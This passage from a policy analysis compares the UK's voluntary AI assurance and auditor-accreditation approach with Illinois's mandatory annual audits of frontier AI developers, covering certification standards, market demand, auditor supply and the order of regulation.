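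The programme also lost its sponsoring department in July 2026, when the prime minister broke up DSIT. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* moves AI strategy and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, and science and innovation to an expanded business department, but does not mention assurance. However, Kanishka Narayan, the minister who launched the consortium, is still responsible for AI.

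### Accrediting the certifiers

The UK has made its most concrete progress on accreditation, although the government had expected more from professionalisation in the near term. UKAS had already begun a pilot to accredit organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI work. In September 2025, UKAS reported that seven certifiers were close to finishing and another 12 had applied. The seven included Schellman, which had certified Anthropic that January. During the pilot, UKAS assessors watched certifiers at work in the UK, the United States, China and India.

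BSI was the first to receive UKAS accreditation, on 17 November 2025 (BSI, 2025). ISOQAR had received it by March 2026, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026), and LRQA also has it.

A customer who sees one of these certificates is relying on both the certifier's check of the company and UKAS's check of the certifier. UKAS used ISO/IEC 17021-1 to check the certifier. This is a general standard for organisations that certify management systems, from food safety to information security. A certifier could satisfy the general parts of that standard and still know too little about AI.

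ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is meant to close this gap. According to AIQI's *ISO/IEC 42006 Course*, it adds AI-specific requirements on competence, impartiality, the audit process and how to calculate the length of an audit. Length matters because a certifier could otherwise win clients by offering a quick, cheap visit. ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* says that one person rarely has all the necessary skills, which it lists as technical AI skills, auditing, ethics, law and knowledge of the client's industry. A certifier will therefore usually need a team.

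Individual auditors can now also obtain an accredited qualification. On 18 August 2026, UKAS accredited PECB, a private company that sells training and certificates, to certify people who implement ISO/IEC 42001 or audit against it. PECB (2026) says it was the first in the world to get this accreditation from UKAS. The roadmap's criticism that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued certificates of competence in AI assurance is therefore out of date. PECB and UKAS made this change before the consortium had finished any of its own work.

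All this accreditation concerns management systems. A PECB-certified auditor should be able to tell whether a company assigns responsibility for AI risks and reviews them regularly, but the certificate does not show that the auditor could test whether a model helps people build weapons, or judge somebody else's test. The UK has no accredited qualification for those skills yet.

### Whether companies will buy audits without a law

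Better auditors are of little use if companies don't hire them. *Auditing AI Without Illusions*, by the writer of the newsletter Wild and Empty, calls the roadmap a sensible first step but "a market-builder, not a mandate". Without rules on who needs an audit, careful companies will pay for one to protect their reputations, and careless ones will benefit from the public's growing trust in AI without paying. The roadmap also has no common format for reports, so a buyer might struggle to compare the audits of two rival products.

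Part of this criticism has an economic basis. Frontier Economics identified four reasons why the assurance market is smaller than it could be. Buyers know less than sellers about the quality of assurance, companies are unsure how AI will develop, nobody coordinates the market, and some of the benefits of assurance go to people who do not pay for it. The roadmap addresses buyers' lack of information and the lack of coordination fairly directly, but it barely addresses the benefits to people who do not pay.

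Suppose an audit of a company's AI system costs £80,000, saves the company £50,000 by catching faults early, and prevents £100,000 of harm to people who are neither customers nor shareholders. Society would gain £70,000, but the company would lose £30,000, so it has no financial reason to buy the audit. A respected register of auditors might win the company some extra sales, because its customers would trust the result more, but the people outside the company would still have no say in the decision. If an AI system caused a catastrophe, nearly all of the harm would fall on them.

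Frontier Economics listed incentives to buy assurance among five possible areas for policy, but the roadmap's actions mostly concern supply. In its 2024 report, DSIT had promised to stimulate demand too, chiefly through an online platform with information and a toolkit for small businesses. These would help companies that don't know about assurance, but not those that have decided it isn't worth the money.

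Lack of awareness seems to be part of the problem. In a survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries, 94% were familiar with compliance audits, but only 62% knew of bias audits and 35% of red-teaming. Only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing UK regulation. DSIT also found that most buyers of assurance mainly wanted to protect their reputation. These buyers may prefer a certificate that customers recognise to a thorough examination that could reveal embarrassing problems.

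techUK disagrees that demand is lacking. In techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), it writes that investors ask for evidence of assurance before putting money into a company, insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and buyers are starting to require good AI governance in contracts. If so, the main shortage is of people who can do the work credibly. The argument is plausible for banks and hospitals, which already buy other kinds of assurance, but techUK gives no figures for how often any of this happens. A January 2026 study for the Alan Turing Institute, Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026), in *Growing the UK’s AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, found that supply and demand were both limited, even in a field where failures can be deadly.

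Some UK demand for AI assurance comes from laws passed elsewhere. DSIT cites research by a forum of British regulators suggesting that a growing number of UK customers look to the EU's AI Act and New York City's bias audit law when they seek assurance. If the voluntary market depends partly on other governments' mandates, its growth is weak evidence that mandates are unnecessary.

### One developer under both systems

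Suppose a US company trains frontier models, has revenue of $5 billion a year, and sells a chatbot in both London and Chicago. This is how the two systems would treat it in 2028 if neither government changes its present rules:

| Question | United Kingdom | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Does it need an audit? | No | Yes, every year |
| Who does the audit? | Anyone the company chooses, if it wants one | An auditor the company chooses, with experience of frontier safety experts and no financial interest in the company |
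| Against what? | A standard the company chooses, such as ISO/IEC 42001 | The Act's main safety duties, including following its own safety framework |
| Who vets the auditor? | UKAS, if the company picks an accredited certifier | Nobody in advance |
| Who reads the report? | The company and anyone it shows | The company; the public gets a summary and a redacted copy |
| What follows a bad result? | The company may fail to get a certificate, or lose one | Bad publicity and a possible fine |

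The UK has the better system for vetting auditors. A developer that wants to impress British customers can hire a certifier that UKAS has observed at work, and UKAS can withdraw the certifier's accreditation if its standards slip. Malackowski and Malackowski point out that Illinois has no board to admit or discipline auditors. The state could presumably object after a developer hired someone plainly unqualified, but it would already have lost a year.

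Illinois does better on nearly everything else. A British company that fails an assessment can keep the result private, correct its paperwork and try another certifier, whereas an Illinois developer must publish a summary of the report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Even so, the consequences of a bad report may be mild. The law firm Akerman compares the Act to US securities law, which requires companies to disclose information and lets investors decide what to do. Illinois can fine a developer for violating the developer's own framework, but the Act doesn't let the state declare a model too dangerous to sell.

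The developer could also pass in one place and fail in the other. A certifier in London might find a well-run management system, while the auditor in Illinois finds that staff skipped two promised tests before a release. Both findings could be correct, and customers who saw only the certificate would not know that the tests were skipped.

Almost every company that makes or uses AI, such as a 40-person company that sells a program for ranking job applicants, is far too small for the Illinois audit law to cover, but the British roadmap is for all of them. In Buckley's account, most organisations that run energy, water and transport systems buy their AI, so the best time to ask for evidence is before they sign a contract. If a supplier could reuse one good assessment with many buyers, each buyer would pay less. However, an AI system that works well at one water company may fail at another with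 older equipment, so buyers would still need some checks of their own.

The breadth of the UK's market is therefore valuable, but it does not replace audits of the few companies whose models could cause a catastrophe. For those companies, the UK relies on the AI Security Institute, which tests models with developers' cooperation. In November 2026 a committee of MPs warned that this cooperation does not guarantee that the institute can see new models before release, or that anyone will act when it disagrees with a company about safety. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims as one of ten critical gaps in the UK's framework. The same committee thinks the UK could become a leading exporter of AI assurance, so it evidently does not see laws and a market as alternatives.

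### Whether the UK will legislate

In 2024 the government said it intended to place binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems, but it has not yet done so. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that the government wants international agreement on safeguards before it introduces a dedicated AI law, and hopes to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to secure that agreement.

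A more limited form of compulsion may come sooner. In October 2026 the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. It could cover a developer if, for example, an energy company relied on its model. This would resemble a regulator's inspection more than an audit, since officials would examine the company or order the tests. techUK argues that the Bill is the wrong way to govern AI and would rather leave it to each industry's regulators.

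Smith, who opposes the clause, worries that developers would keep their best models out of the UK, which has no general-purpose frontier developer of its own. She cites research finding that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Her concern is fair for a country with a small share of the market, but the UK delays happened without any audit requirement, so they do not show how much delay an audit law would add. An annual company audit like the one in Illinois also would not have to delay any release.

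### How many auditors there are

Trade groups opposed the Illinois audit requirement as premature because there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or established safety standards. The lack of certified auditors may be the easiest of the three problems to fix.

Illinois needs very few auditors. Apollo Research is using six people for four months, or two person-years of work, to examine part of OpenAI's safety work. If a full Illinois audit took three times as much work and ten developers needed one, the state would need the equivalent of 60 full-time auditors. The UK's AI Security Institute alone has more than a hundred technical experts (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The estimate is rough, and the institute's staff are not available for hire, but the comparison suggests that enough people have the technical ability. The UK's 12,500 or so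 AI assurance workers are a much less relevant comparison, because few of them are likely to have worked on frontier models.

The harder task is finding people who are technically able, trained in auditing and independent of the developers. Malackowski and Malackowski consider three groups of candidates. The large accounting firms know how to check an organisation against stated rules and can hire technical staff, but they have to work out how to fit frontier model testing into their methods. Specialist evaluators understand the models, but they mostly test them and have less experience of checking compliance, and many have research ties to developers. Standards bodies write methods but do not normally sign audit reports.

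A joint team could combine these skills, with an accounting firm leading the audit and signing the report while evaluators run the tests. The Illinois competence rule seems to allow this. The team would have to reconcile two ways of working, because accountants prefer to check against a fixed rule, as the audits under the EU's Digital Services Act showed, while evaluators are used to looking for problems that no rule anticipated. If the accountants set the terms, the evaluators might be asked only to confirm that tests took place, and not to judge whether the tests were any good.

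The skills shortage differs in scale outside frontier AI, where the UK has thousands of companies that might want an AI system checked. A skills framework and recognised qualifications could help a great deal there, because universities would know what to teach and employers would know whom to hire.

### Profession first or mandate first

The UK is trying to build an AI assurance profession in the hope that demand will follow, while Illinois has taken the opposite approach and created the demand first. Earlier cases give some support to both.

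Malackowski and Malackowski's favourite example of the first is Underwriters Laboratories, which an insurance investigator founded in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products. No law required manufacturers to use it at the start, but insurers had a strong reason to want the tests because they were paying for buildings destroyed by electrical fires. The case shows that a profession can grow without a mandate if somebody who bears the losses insists on checks. It is hard to say who would do that for frontier AI. AI insurers have much less experience of claims, and their policies would cover only a small part of the damage from a catastrophe.

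Narayan used the history of nineteenth-century factories to argue that institutions with expertise matter as much as laws, which fits his government's approach. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. But the inspectors also needed a law to enforce, which the UK's assurance profession will not have.

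Experience with recent audit laws suggests that a mandate brings in auditors quickly but does not ensure that they do good work. Firms came forward to audit online platforms under EU law and hiring tools under New York City law, so a lack of willing auditors was not the main problem in either place. Many of the audits were of doubtful value because the standards were vague and, in New York, the city hardly enforced the law.

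A delayed mandate could avoid some of these problems. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, answers the trade groups that the Illinois audits begin only in 2028, a year after most of the Act takes effect, which gives developers, regulators and auditors time to prepare. A fixed date also gives auditors a reason to invest that the UK's voluntary market can't offer. But Illinois has not told anyone to write the missing standards in the meantime, and California's register of auditors need not open until January 2029, a year after the first Illinois audits are due. Audits under the White House accord can help fill the gap only if the auditors publish enough about their methods for others to learn from them.

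For frontier developers, the better order is probably to pass the mandate first, have it take effect a year or two later, and fund work on tests and qualifications in the meantime. There are few of these companies, the possible harm to outsiders is large, and voluntary demand for audits is unlikely to be strong where they are most needed. For the thousands of ordinary businesses that use AI, the UK's order makes more sense. A general mandate now would force many of them to buy audits from people with no recognised qualifications, against standards that are still changing, and most of their systems do not pose enough risk to justify it.

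The two approaches could also help each other. The UK's consortium is due to finish its skills framework by about June 2027, six months before the Illinois Act requires developers to have an auditor. The Act doesn't specify how an auditor should demonstrate competence, so a developer could use the British framework to choose one. That would help only if the framework covers testing frontier models, which the consortium still has time to include.
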